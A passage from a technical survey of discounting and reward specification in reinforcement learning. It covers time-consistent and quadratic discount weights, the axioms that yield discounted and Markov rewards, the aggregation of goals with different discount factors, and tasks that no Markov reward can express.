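The agent can take the 4 at once, or take 1 and choose between the other two streams at step 2. It would like 1, 1, 3. But at step 2 the remaining rewards 3, 0 will be worth 9 and the remaining rewards 1, 3 only 6, so it would end up with 1, 3, 0. The agent should therefore take the 4.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a policy always exists if rewards in the far future eventually stop mattering. Under this policy, no player can do better by changing its own action while all the others keep theirs. But there may be several such policies, with different results. For example, in one version of the waiting problem, switching at steps 1, 2, 3, … gives a reward of ½, ⅔, ¾, …, and the agent looks two steps ahead. One solution is to switch only at even steps. At an odd step, the agent waits because it expects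 to switch at the next step for a larger reward. At an even step, it switches because it expects to wait at the next one and ignores anything later. Switching only at odd steps is a solution for the same reason. The agent gets ⅔ in the first case and ½ in the second, and the theory does not determine which solution it follows. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to choose time-consistent weights from the start.

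### Weights attached to dates

Hutter avoids reversals without geometric weights by attaching the weights to dates. Number the steps from 1 and fix a weight $\gamma_k$ for each step $k$, once and for all, so that the weights have a finite sum. (Here $\gamma_k$ is simply the weight of step $k$, which need not be a power of anything.) At step $k$, the agent values the rewards ahead at

$$V_k=\frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\sum_{i=k}^{\infty}\gamma_i r_i,\qquad \Gamma_k=\sum_{i=k}^{\infty}\gamma_i$$

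Dividing by the remaining weight $\Gamma_k$ keeps values on the same scale as rewards, so a constant reward of 1 is worth 1 at any step. The division cannot change the agent's choice, because at any given step it divides the value of every stream by the same number. The weight of step 12 relative to step 11 is the same whether the agent is at step 1 or step 11, so the agent has no reason to revise its plan.

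Hutter compares several families of weights. The effective horizon is again the half-weight point, and the last column gives his other measure of the horizon. The entries for power and near-harmonic weights are approximations that hold for large $k$.

| Weights | $\gamma_k$ | $\Gamma_k$ | Effective horizon | $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | $\gamma^k$ | $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$ | $\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$ | $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
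| Quadratic | $1/(k(k+1))$ | $1/k$ | $k$ | $k+1$ |
| Power, $\varepsilon>0$ | $k^{-1-\varepsilon}$ | $k^{-\varepsilon}/\varepsilon$ | $(2^{1/\varepsilon}-1)\,k$ | $k/\varepsilon$ |
| Near-harmonic | $1/(k\ln^2k)$ | $1/\ln k$ | $k^2$ | $k\ln k$ |

At step 100, an agent with $\gamma=0.95$ still has a horizon of 13.5 steps. The horizon is 100 steps with quadratic weights, 300 with power weights at $\varepsilon=½$, and about 10,000 with near-harmonic weights.

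Under quadratic discounting, step $k$ has weight $1/(k(k+1))=1/k-1/(k+1)$, so the weights from step $k$ onwards telescope to $1/k$. The weights from step $2k$ onwards sum to $1/(2k)$, which is half as much. An agent at step $k$ therefore places half its remaining weight on the next $k$ steps, and its horizon, measured by this halfway point, equals its age.

Such an agent becomes more patient over time, and it foresees and agrees with this change. If it can have a reward of 1 at step $k$ or 1.5 at step $k+1$, it prefers to wait when $1.5\,k/(k+2)>1$, which means $k>4$. It takes the 1 at steps 1 to 3 and waits from step 5 on, and at step 1 it already prefers to wait in those later choices.

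The same thing happens with the four streams if the agent reaches their common starting state at step $k$:

| Step at which the choice arises | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.500 | 1.000 | 2.167 | 1.833 |
| 8 | 2.000 | 1.778 | 1.933 | 1.911 |
| 9 | 1.900 | 1.800 | 1.936 | 1.918 |
| 20 | 1.429 | 1.905 | 1.961 | 1.957 |

The agent picks A up to step 8 and C from step 9 on. Its best action in a state now depends on the date, so a stationary policy is no longer enough. The Bellman equation for quadratic weights needs a separate value for each date:

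$$V_k(s)=\max_a\Big[\frac{1}{k+1}\,r(s,a)+\frac{k}{k+1}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{k+1}(s')\Big]$$

The need for time-dependent policies is easy to overlook in practice. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) repeats the criticism that a 2019 attempt to use hyperbolic discounting with neural networks ignored it. The paper's own time-consistent method outperformed the 2019 method.

### Which weights are time consistent

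Lattimore and Hutter allow the agent to adopt an entirely new set of weights at each step. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent at step $k$ gives to the reward at step $t$. They prove that the agent is time consistent in every environment if and only if, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\qquad\text{for all }t\ge k$$

So the weights at later steps can only be rescaled copies of the original ones, and Hutter's scheme covers every time-consistent case.

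Rescaling the weights leaves the agent's preferences unchanged because it multiplies the values of all plans by the same factor. Any other change reverses some preference. Suppose that at step 1 the agent gives step 5 a weight of 0.2 and step 6 a weight of 0.1, so it is indifferent between ½ at step 5 and 1 at step 6. If the ratio of the two weights has changed by step 5, the agent is no longer indifferent, and slightly adjusting one of the rewards gives a strict preference at step 1 that reverses by step 5. To avoid reversals, the ratio must stay the same for every pair of dates, so all the weights must change by a common factor. Strotz's result follows, because if the weights also depend only on delay, then $d^2_{t+1}=d^1_t$, and the theorem makes $d^1_t$ a fixed multiple of $d^1_{t+1}$.

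The theorem also rules out an agent that discounts geometrically but raises its $\gamma$ as it ages. At step 1, with $\gamma=0.5$, the agent plans to take a reward of 1 at step 10 rather than 1.5 at step 11. If its $\gamma$ has risen to 0.9 by step 10, it waits for the 1.5. The quadratic agent also grows more patient, but its weights at step 1 already account for that growth.

Small departures from consistency cause only small losses. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss, measured with the weights used at step 1, is at most roughly the sum of the differences between the weights used at successive steps. Rounding errors in a geometric discount therefore cannot cause a large loss, and neither can cutting off a consistent discount at a sufficiently distant step.

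*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) separates three properties that geometric discounting combines. Preferences are stationary if, at any given time, delaying two dated rewards equally does not change which one the agent prefers. They are time invariant if the agent's preferences between rewards at given delays from the present do not change over time. They are time consistent if the agent's preference between two dated rewards is the same whenever it considers them.

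| Weights | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | yes | yes | yes |
| $1/(1+t)$, by delay | no | yes | no |
| $1/(k(k+1))$, by date | no | no | yes |
| Geometric, but with a new $\gamma$ at each age | yes | no | no |

Halevy proves that any two of the properties imply the third, so no row has exactly two. An agent that wants consistency without geometric weights must therefore let its preferences vary with the date. Wolfgang Schwarz argues that giving up stationarity is no great loss, since it has no intuitive appeal of its own. People whose preferences about wine depend on the date can still agree with their future selves about whether wine on day 10 is better than none.

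Halevy also tested the three properties on students. They chose between 100 dollars immediately and 99 to 110 dollars a week later, and between the same amounts with both payments delayed by about a month. They chose again after that month. Of the 117 students in the main experiment and 59 in a second one, more than half were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those were stationary. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences, so hyperbolic weights cannot explain why that half changed their minds. One possible reason is an unforeseen need for cash. The results also show that the 30-day and 31-day choices, made on a single day, are weak evidence of inconsistency, because someone whose weights depend on dates could answer in the same way and still carry out every plan.

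### The average and the distant future

Unlike Blackwell, Hutter keeps the weights fixed and studies how $V_k$ changes as the agent's age $k$ grows. His theorem requires bounded rewards and weights that never increase and have a finite sum. Under these conditions, if the long-run average reward and the limit of $V_k$ both exist, they are equal. The environment does not have to be an MDP.

The condition that weights never increase is necessary. If every odd step had weight 0, the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … would be worth 0 at every age, while its average is ½.

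Whether one limit guarantees the other depends on how fast the horizon $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$ grows:

- If it grows at least in proportion to $k$, then $V_k$ has a limit whenever the average exists.
- If it grows at most in proportion to $k$, then the average exists whenever $V_k$ has a limit.

Quadratic and power weights meet both conditions, so under these weights the two limits exist for exactly the same streams. Geometric weights meet only the condition for slow growth, and near-harmonic weights meet only the condition for fast growth. Hutter shows that neither condition can be relaxed, because whenever weights violate one, some stream of 0s and 1s has the first limit but not the second.

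The proof of the first guarantee rewrites $V_k$ in terms of averages. Weights that never increase are a mixture of flat windows, each of which counts all rewards from step $k$ to some later step $j$ equally:

$$V_k=\frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\sum_{j=k}^{\infty}(\gamma_j-\gamma_{j+1})\sum_{i=k}^{j}r_i$$

The inner sum is the difference between two running totals, each equal to a number of steps times an average. If all the averages from step $k-1$ onwards are within $\epsilon$ of a number $\alpha$, then $V_k$ is within $(1+2k\gamma_k/\Gamma_k)\,\epsilon$ of $\alpha$. For quadratic weights, the ratio $k\gamma_k/\Gamma_k$ is below 1, so the error is at most $3\epsilon$. For geometric weights, the ratio is $(1-\gamma)k$, which grows without limit, so the bound is uninformative when $k$ is large.

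Two streams show how each guarantee can fail:

| Stream | Average | Geometric $V_k$, $\gamma=0.9$ | Quadratic $V_k$ | Near-harmonic $V_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | ½ | alternates between 0.526 and 0.474 | tends to ½ | tends to ½ |
| Runs of doubling length | swings between ⅓ and ⅔ | swings between almost 0 and almost 1 | swings between ⅓ and ⅔ | tends to ½ |

On the alternating stream, a geometric agent of any age assigns a value of $1/(1+\gamma)$ when a 1 is next and $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ when a 0 is next. Its horizon stays fixed, so the next reward always matters equally. With quadratic weights, the next reward matters less as the agent ages, and the stream is worth about 0.693 at step 1 and 0.502 at step 101.

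The doubling stream has the opposite problem. Each run begins at a step $2^n$ and lasts for $2^n$ steps, which equals the quadratic agent's horizon at that step. Each run therefore carries half of the remaining weight, and the value at the start of a run of 1s is ½ + ⅛ + … = ⅔. With near-harmonic weights, the remaining weight at step $2^n$ is proportional to $1/n$, so the next run carries only $1/(n+1)$ of it. Late in the stream, the agent therefore averages over many runs, and $V_k$ converges to ½ even though the average reward does not converge.

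The theorem concerns the value of a single stream's future rewards, evaluated from late steps. It does not imply that an agent with quadratic weights maximizes the average. At step 1 this agent picks A, whose average is 1, over C, whose average is 2. The value of its future then converges to its average reward, as the theorem requires, but that average is 1 rather than 2.

### Learning with a growing horizon

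A growing horizon does help when mistakes are reversible. Recall the agent with $\gamma=0.9$ that kept to a lever paying 0.6 and never tried the second one, which had a 10% chance of paying 1 at every step. With quadratic weights, trying the second lever at step $k$ adds

$$0.1\times0.4\times\frac1k-0.9\times0.6\times\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$$

to the value at step 1. The first term is the possible gain over the whole remaining future, and the second is the possible loss of a single reward. The loss shrinks faster with age, so trying is better than never trying from step 13 on. The best time to try is step 25 or 26, which are equally good. Hutter reports that, in bandit problems and in ergodic MDPs generally, quadratic weights allow policies that eventually perform as well as if the agent had known the environment from the start.

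The advantage disappears when the range of possible environments is very broad. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) consider all deterministic environments that a computer program could generate. They call a policy weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best achievable value averages zero in the long run. Such a policy exists for geometric weights, although no program can compute it, but none exists for the weights $1/(k(k+1))$.

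When an agent's horizon equals its age, useful exploration takes up a fixed share of its life. Suppose one lever gives a reward of ½ and another gives slightly less, but a long unbroken run of pulls on the second might unlock something better. A run from step $t$ to step $2t$ is short enough to matter to this agent. If it keeps making such runs, it loses a constant fraction of its average value. If it stops, it will miss the better reward in an environment that has one. A geometric agent can ignore rewards that take much longer than its horizon to discover, so it can explore to a limited depth and do so less and less often.

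Later work has kept to bounded horizons for this reason. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) tentatively conjectures that no agent with an unbounded horizon can meet the stricter standard that the shortfall itself must vanish, because the agent's horizon might grow faster than its knowledge. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results to date-based weights only if the weights decay faster than some geometric sequence.

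### Where to start counting

Hutter recommends quadratic weights because they do not require the designer to choose a time scale in advance. However, the designer still sets the initial horizon by choosing which moment counts as step 1, much as they would by choosing $\gamma$. If the count begins 1,000 steps before someone switches the agent on, its first horizon is about 1,000 steps instead of 1. The unit of time makes little difference, since the horizon equals the agent's age in any unit.

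Two identical machines that face the four streams at the same moment will act differently if one is 8 steps old and the other 9, even though the rewards ahead of them are the same. It is also unclear whether the count should begin when the machine is built, when its training ends or when it receives its present task, and whether it should restart after a repair. The effect of the starting point fades with time, because horizons of 1,000,000 and 1,001,000 steps are nearly the same, but it can last if it changes an irreversible choice early on.

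Hutter argues for letting age matter by analogy with humans, suggesting that people aged $k$ years usually do not plan for more than perhaps the next $k$ years. That may be true at age 20, but few 90-year-olds plan for the next 90 years.

However, an agent's age can be evidence of how likely it is to end. Suppose the agent has a constant but unknown chance $h$ of ending at each step, and that its initial probability density for $h$ is $2h$, so that high values are likelier than low ones. The probability that it is still running at step $k$ is then $2/(k(k+1))$, which gives the quadratic weights. In effect, the agent mixes many discount factors. Each step it survives is evidence that $h$ is low, so an older agent should look further ahead. Step 1 is the moment at which the initial density applied. This argument supports quadratic weights only for an agent with this uncertainty about $h$. If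 the designer knows $h$, the weights should be geometric, and if the agent wears out, its horizon should shrink with age.

A starting date can also matter morally. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, imagine twins who inherit a fortune on their sixtieth birthday and a planner who divides it equally between them. Ten years later Ada, who is impatient, has spent much more of her share than Bertha. A planner with time-invariant preferences ignores the past and divides what is left equally again, taking money from Bertha. A time-consistent planner counts from the day of the inheritance and leaves Bertha's savings alone, which most people would find fairer.

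In their second case, which has no such date, a nation owns an oil field and the citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract. Millner and Heal expect each generation to weigh the future from its own standpoint, so time invariance describes its behaviour better, even though later generations may overturn its plan. The controller that manages a reservoir for two hundred years is in a similar position. The people who depend on the water in year 100 have the same claim to it whether the controller is new or a century old, so its age is no reason to change how much their benefits count.

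## Which preferences a sum of rewards can express

The rules so far take the rewards as given and differ in how they combine them. A designer usually starts with a goal, such as a clean house or a safe journey, and has to find rewards that express it. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward signal that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains why this matters by combining it with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If Sutton and McCarthy are both right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence.

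One way to test the hypothesis is to ask what conditions preferences must satisfy for a sum of rewards to reproduce them.

### From preferences to a discounted sum

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, credits Koopmans's 1960 paper with the first derivation of a discounted sum from axioms. The preferences concern streams of outcomes $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$, which might be meals rather than numbers. Two conditions do most of the work:

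- **Separability**: if two streams have the same outcome at some step, it makes no difference to their ranking what that outcome is.
- **Stationarity**: putting the same outcome in front of two streams does not change which is better.

The preferences of someone who dislikes eating the same dinner twice in a row violate separability, because whether they prefer fish or steak tonight depends on which they will eat tomorrow.

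The discounted sum follows in four steps:

1. Suppose the ranking is complete and continuous, and at least three steps matter. Separability then implies that each step makes its own contribution, so the value of a stream is $u_0(x_0)+u_1(x_1)+u_2(x_2)+\dots$ Gérard Debreu proved this for finitely many steps, and a suitable continuity condition extends it to endless streams.
2. Put an outcome $c$ in front of every stream. The values become $u_0(c)+u_1(x_0)+u_2(x_1)+\dots$, and by stationarity they rank the streams as before.
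3. Two sums of this kind rank all streams alike only if the terms of one are a fixed positive multiple of the terms of the other, apart from constants. Calling the multiple $\gamma$ gives $u_{k+1}=\gamma u_k$ at every step, and so $u_k=\gamma^k u_0$.
4. If $\gamma$ were 1 or more, the sum would diverge for some constant streams. A finite value for every stream therefore requires $\gamma<1$.

The reward at each step is $u_0(x_k)$, which need not be proportional to any physical quantity. Suppose the numbers in streams C and D are amounts of food and $u_0$ is the square root. The first two steps of C are then worth $\sqrt3$ and those of D are worth $\sqrt2+\gamma$, so D is better whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.32. An agent with preferences of this form can therefore dislike steps without food, but it can't dislike them more after a step with a lot of food, because the contribution of one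 step would then depend on the step before.

### Five axioms for lotteries

Koopmans's streams are certain, but most agents have to choose between lotteries. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over lotteries whose possible results are finite histories. Each history is a sequence of transitions, and a transition is one observation together with the action that the agent takes in response. The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

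- **Completeness**: the agent prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity**: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ is at least as good as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
- **Independence**: mixing $A$ and $B$ with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity**: if $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

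Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if they rank all lotteries by the expected value of some function $u$. Only the zero point and the unit of $u$ are arbitrary.

The four axioms are enough to define a reward. When transition $t$ follows history $h$, the reward can be the increase in utility, $u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$. These increases add up to the utility of the whole history. But each one may depend on everything that came before, so computing it may require remembering the entire history. Guaranteeing a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition, requires a fifth axiom.

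The fifth axiom compares the sizes of two preferences. Suppose $A$ is better than $B$ by $\alpha$ times as much as $C$ is better than $D$:

$$u(A)-u(B)=\alpha\,[u(C)-u(D)]$$

Moving the negative terms to the other side, dividing by $1+\alpha$ and writing $p$ for $1/(1+\alpha)$ gives

$$p\,u(A)+(1-p)\,u(D)=p\,u(B)+(1-p)\,u(C)$$

Each side is now the expected utility of a lottery, so the claim about sizes means that the agent is indifferent between the two lotteries. We can therefore state the claim without assigning numbers to utility.

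Let $t\cdot A$ be the lottery $A$ with transition $t$ put in front. In a discounted sum, the extra step shrinks the difference between $A$ and $B$ by some factor $\gamma(t)$. So $t\cdot A$ should be better than $t\cdot B$ by $\gamma(t)$ times as much as $A$ is better than $B$. Substituting this into the formula, with $p=1/(1+\gamma(t))$, gives the axiom that Bowling and colleagues call temporal $\gamma$-indifference:

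$$p\,(t\cdot A)+(1-p)\,B\ \sim\ p\,(t\cdot B)+(1-p)\,A$$

The sign $\sim$ means indifference. If $\gamma(t)=1$, both probabilities are ½, so the agent has an even chance of going through $t$ in either lottery, and it does not mind whether $t$ delays $A$ or $B$.

The main theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for some reward function $r$ and some discount function $\gamma$ with values from 0 to 1. The proof is short. Set the utility of the empty history to 0 and let $r(t)$ be the utility of $t$ alone. Taking $A=h$ and the empty history as $B$, the fifth axiom becomes the equation after multiplication by $1+\gamma(t)$. Conversely, the equation implies that $u(t\cdot h)-\gamma(t)u(h)$ is the same for every history $h$, and rearranging this for two histories gives back the axiom.

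Applying the equation repeatedly gives a sum:

$$u(t_1t_2t_3)=r(t_1)+\gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2)+\gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3)$$

A factor of 1 everywhere gives the plain total, a constant factor below 1 gives geometric discounting, and a factor of 0 marks the end of an episode. The preferences determine which of these applies, so a designer who starts from preferences does not choose $\gamma$ separately.

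If $\gamma(t)$ can be any positive number, the fifth axiom is equivalent to a simpler one by Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh, under which $A$ is at least as good as $B$ exactly when $t\cdot A$ is at least as good as $t\cdot B$. This is stationarity applied to lotteries. It implies more than stationarity for streams known with certainty, because two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero point and unit. Putting $t$ in front can therefore only shift utility by some amount $r(t)$ and rescale it by some factor $\gamma(t)$.

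### Policies that never stop

The theorem covers only finite histories. To compare policies that run forever, Bowling and colleagues separately assume eventual preference. Under this assumption, one policy is at least as good as another if, from some $n$ onwards, its lottery over the first $n$ transitions is always at least as good as the other's.

This is a form of overtaking, and it has the same gaps, even though the preferences over finite histories are complete. Discounting removes most of these gaps but not all. At $\gamma=½$, the streams 1, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, … and 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, 3, … both have a discounted sum of 2, but the difference between their discounted running totals keeps changing sign (1, −½, ¼, −⅛, …), so neither stream is eventually at least as good as the other.

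Bowling and colleagues also prove that, without discounting, a policy with a higher gain is eventually preferred, and that if two policies have equal gains, the one with the higher bias is eventually preferred. Their framework therefore covers an agent that compares gain first and bias second, but not one that cares only about gain. An agent that cares only about gain would be indifferent between B and C, whereas eventual preference ranks C above B.

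Pitis handles endless sequences in another way, by requiring horizon continuity. If an agent follows a plan for $n$ steps and then does something else, then as $n$ grows, the utility must approach that of the full plan. This condition gives every policy a finite utility, but it excludes the average reward, which depends entirely on what happens after any given step.

### Three paths along a cliff

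Pitis questions the fixed discount factor with an example. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down one path at a time but cannot climb back up. The utilities are:

| Behaviour | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 100 |
| Start on the middle path and jump down at once | 80 |
| Start on the middle path and jump down after one step | 70 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 |
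| Start on the high path and jump down twice at once | 70 |
| Start on the high path and jump down twice after one step | 60 |
| Stay on the high path | 50 |

No fixed discount factor fits these reasonable-looking utilities if the state is just the agent's current path. One step on the middle path followed by a jump is worth 70, and the jump alone is worth 80, so the reward for the step must be $70-80\gamma$. By the same reasoning, the reward for a step on the high path must be $60-70\gamma$, which is lower by $10(1-\gamma)$. An agent that stays on a path collects its reward forever, which multiplies the difference by $1/(1-\gamma)$. Staying on the middle path must therefore be worth 10 more than staying on the high path, whatever $\gamma$ is, but in the table it is worth 50 less.

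The utilities do fit if the discount factor depends on the state and action. If a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, staying there is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and taking one step before descending is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. If a step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875, staying there is worth 0, and taking one step before jumping is worth 0.875 × 80 = 70. Such factors violate Koopmans's separability, because what happens at one step changes how much all later steps count.

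Pitis derives this form from seven axioms. Besides the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and horizon continuity, he requires the agent to be indifferent between policies that lead to identical behaviour, and to rank the ways of continuing after an action as it ranked them before taking it. The axioms apply to prospects, which are pairs of a starting state and a policy, rather than to completed histories. It is unclear whether a completed history that includes a narrow escape should be judged by what happened or by what could have happened.

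In this framework a discount factor can exceed 1, as long as later rewards count for less and less in the long run. Suppose an agent tries to stay on the high path, where the factor is 1.2, but half the time it slips to the middle path and then jumps down at once. The value of trying to stay solves $U=25+1.2\,(½U+½\times80)$, so $U=182.5$. This is finite because the agent is almost certain to slip eventually.

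A designer who needs only the best policy can still use a fixed discount factor. Pitis proves that for every $\gamma<1$ exactly one reward function reproduces the utilities of the best policy and of any single action followed by that policy. However, these rewards can rank worse policies incorrectly. For example, suppose an agent on the high path has not discovered the jump from the middle path to the low one. With the rewards that fit at $\gamma=0.9$, it values staying at −30 and moving permanently to the middle path at −20, so it moves, even though the true utilities are 50 for staying and −2 for moving.

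Pitis chose the numbers himself, so the example shows that such preferences are coherent but not that anyone has them. Still, a designer who uses a fixed discount factor is assuming something these axioms do not require.

### Combining goals with different discount factors

Varying discount factors also arise when an agent serves several goals. Suppose a household robot gives equal weight to Alice, whose discount factor is 0.9, and Bob, whose discount factor is 0.5. A reward $k$ steps away has weight $(0.9^k+0.5^k)/2$, so the weights are 1, 0.7, 0.53, 0.427, … The ratio of each weight to the one before is 0.7, then 0.757, then 0.806, and it approaches 0.9.

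If the robot can collect 1 now or 1.35 at the next step, the later reward is worth 0.945, so it takes the 1. If both rewards are one step further away, they are worth 0.7 and about 0.716, so it plans to wait for the larger one. The robot's preference reverses when both rewards are delayed equally, although Alice and Bob are each consistent.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows how much this can cost. At each step an agent either plays, for a reward of 0.5 discounted at 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3 discounted at 0.9. It adds up the two discounted sums:

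| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same table and plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

His impossibility theorem generalizes the example by showing that no method of combining goals into one preference can meet all of the following conditions. The individual goals and the combined preference must all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and be time consistent. If every goal is indifferent between two prospects, the combined preference must be too. Every goal must have some influence, and the method must work for any set of goals.

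The proof starts from a theorem by John Harsanyi. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and the indifference condition, the combined value is a constant plus a weighted sum of the goals' values, with the same weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ in every state. Now take two ways of continuing after some action, equally good for goal 2 but different by $d$ for goal 1:

- After the action, the combined values differ by $w_1d$. Before the action, they should differ by $\gamma w_1d$, where $\gamma$ is the combined discount factor.
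- Goal 1 alone sees a difference of $\gamma_1d$ before the action, which makes the combined difference $w_1\gamma_1d$.

So $\gamma=\gamma_1$. The same argument with the goals exchanged gives $\gamma=\gamma_2$, so the goals can be combined only if their discount factors are equal.

Pitis remedies this by letting the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's own discount factor. In the example, play and work both start with a weight of 1, and after one step their weights are 0.5 and 0.9. Playing once more before working is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, and working immediately is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan.

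The rewards are no longer Markov in the original state, but adding one number per goal to the state makes them Markov again. This adds much less to the state than the full history would, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. If the discount factors are constant, the weights depend only on time, so adding the current time step to the state is enough.

The drawback of time consistency is that the first step's preferences govern all later ones. After ten steps, Bob's weight has fallen to about 1/357 of Alice's. He will care very much about step 10 when he reaches it, even though he cared little about it at step 0. Pitis regards this as a strong argument against relying on time consistency over long horizons.

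He suggests a compromise called historical discounting, in which each new weight is a mixture of the weight inherited from the past and a fresh one. In his example, the agent gradually comes to value occasional play instead of constant play. With inherited weights alone, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the first step's preferences but ignores the new taste. With fresh weights alone, it plays five times in a row and then every tenth step, which is worth 2.635. With 95% inherited weight, it plays once, works for 23 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is worth 3.163. By the first step's preferences, the compromise is only slightly worse than using inherited weights alone, but the right mixture is an ethical question that the example does not settle.

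### Tasks beyond any Markov reward

Even a single goal may need a reward that depends on history. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) treat a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies or a partial ranking of histories of a fixed length. For each kind, they find tasks that no Markov reward can express.

In one of their examples, an agent has two states and two actions, and an acceptable policy uses a different action in each state. If a reward function makes both acceptable policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so using the same action in both states is optimal too. Markov rewards also can't express the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, when any direction is acceptable. Both tasks become expressible if the state records the agent's earlier choice.

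Another of their counterexamples is weaker because it requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches, which no reward can enforce. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that policies that produce identical histories rank equally.

For a known finite environment, Abel and colleagues give algorithms that find a suitable reward function or show that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. They applied one to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets were not expressible, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

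Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter standard, by which a reward function must rank all policies correctly. If a task is only a single stationary deterministic policy, some reward function always makes it optimal. But learning algorithms rarely find the optimum in a complex environment, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters in practice. Under this standard, three kinds of task cause trouble:

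- **Several goals.** Even with equal discount factors, one Markov reward can replace several only if the combined objective amounts to a weighted sum. Maximizing whichever goal is doing worst does not qualify, because the best action can depend on which goal has fallen behind.
- **Aversion to risk.** An agent might prefer a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. For $\gamma\ge½$, if two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories alike, their discounted sums differ only in zero point and unit. No Markov reward can therefore have a discounted sum equal to, say, the logarithm of another's.
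- **What remains possible.** Consider the instruction always to be able to return to the start. In a known environment, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and reward the agent accordingly. But no single reward function works in every environment.

Other ways to specify a goal have limits too. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 of them. The average reward, reward machines (which give rewards a small memory) and temporal logic (which states what must happen always or eventually) can each express a task that the other two cannot. The paper finds no method that is both the most expressive and easy to optimize.

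### Objections to the axioms

Experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people regularly violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that the axioms describe goals rather than the behaviour of those who pursue them, so a person can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. This reply is fair if someone can state the goal, but it is little help to a designer who has to infer the goal from behaviour.

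Few people object to transitivity. Completeness is more doubtful, because someone may have no view on whether justice matters more than mercy, which is different from being indifferent. Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without this axiom in 1962. An agent without a preference can still act by picking arbitrarily, so having to act does not require complete preferences. Continuity fails if one consideration takes priority over any amount of another, and dropping the continuity axiom leads to values that are not real numbers.

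Independence conflicts with constraints. Suppose a taxi must maximize its earnings while using at most 1 unit of energy on average. The fast route earns 10 and uses 2 units, and the slow route earns 6 and uses 1, so only the slow route is allowed. Now suppose there is an even chance that no passenger turns up and the taxi earns and uses nothing. Planning to take the fast route then earns 5 and uses 1 unit on average, so it is allowed, and it is better than planning to take the slow route, which earns 3 on average. Mixing both routes with the same third option has reversed their order.

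Bowling and colleagues answer that such a goal also violates a principle that is harder to reject, namely that what an agent should do after an event should not depend on whether the event was once uncertain. The taxi plans to take the fast route if a passenger turns up, but once one does, the plan's expected energy use is 2 units, and the taxi must take the slow route to meet the constraint. The reply works if the limit applies to each trip separately. But a fleet company may mean the limit as an average over all trips, including those that never happened, in which case the taxi should keep to its plan. The company's goal is coherent but still violates independence, so no expected sum of rewards ranks all its options correctly.

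Temporal $\gamma$-indifference excludes preferences that depend on habit or variety, and many attitudes to risk. The usual defence is to put whatever matters about the past into the state. For example, if an agent maximizes the expected square root of its total reward, the state must include the running total $T$. A new reward $r$ then adds $\sqrt{T+r}-\sqrt T$ to the agent's utility, which depends only on the latest transition.

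This defence does not work for every attitude to risk. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that penalizes the variance of its total reward. It first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. With a large enough penalty, it should choose the opposite of what it received, which requires memory. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and say that a larger state solves it. With a larger state, a reward function can make this policy optimal, but it cannot reproduce the agent's whole ranking, because a variance penalty also violates independence. If the agent subtracts the variance from the mean, it prefers a sure 10 to a sure 0. Mixing each equally with a sure 0 reverses this preference, because the first then has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores −20, while the second still scores 0.

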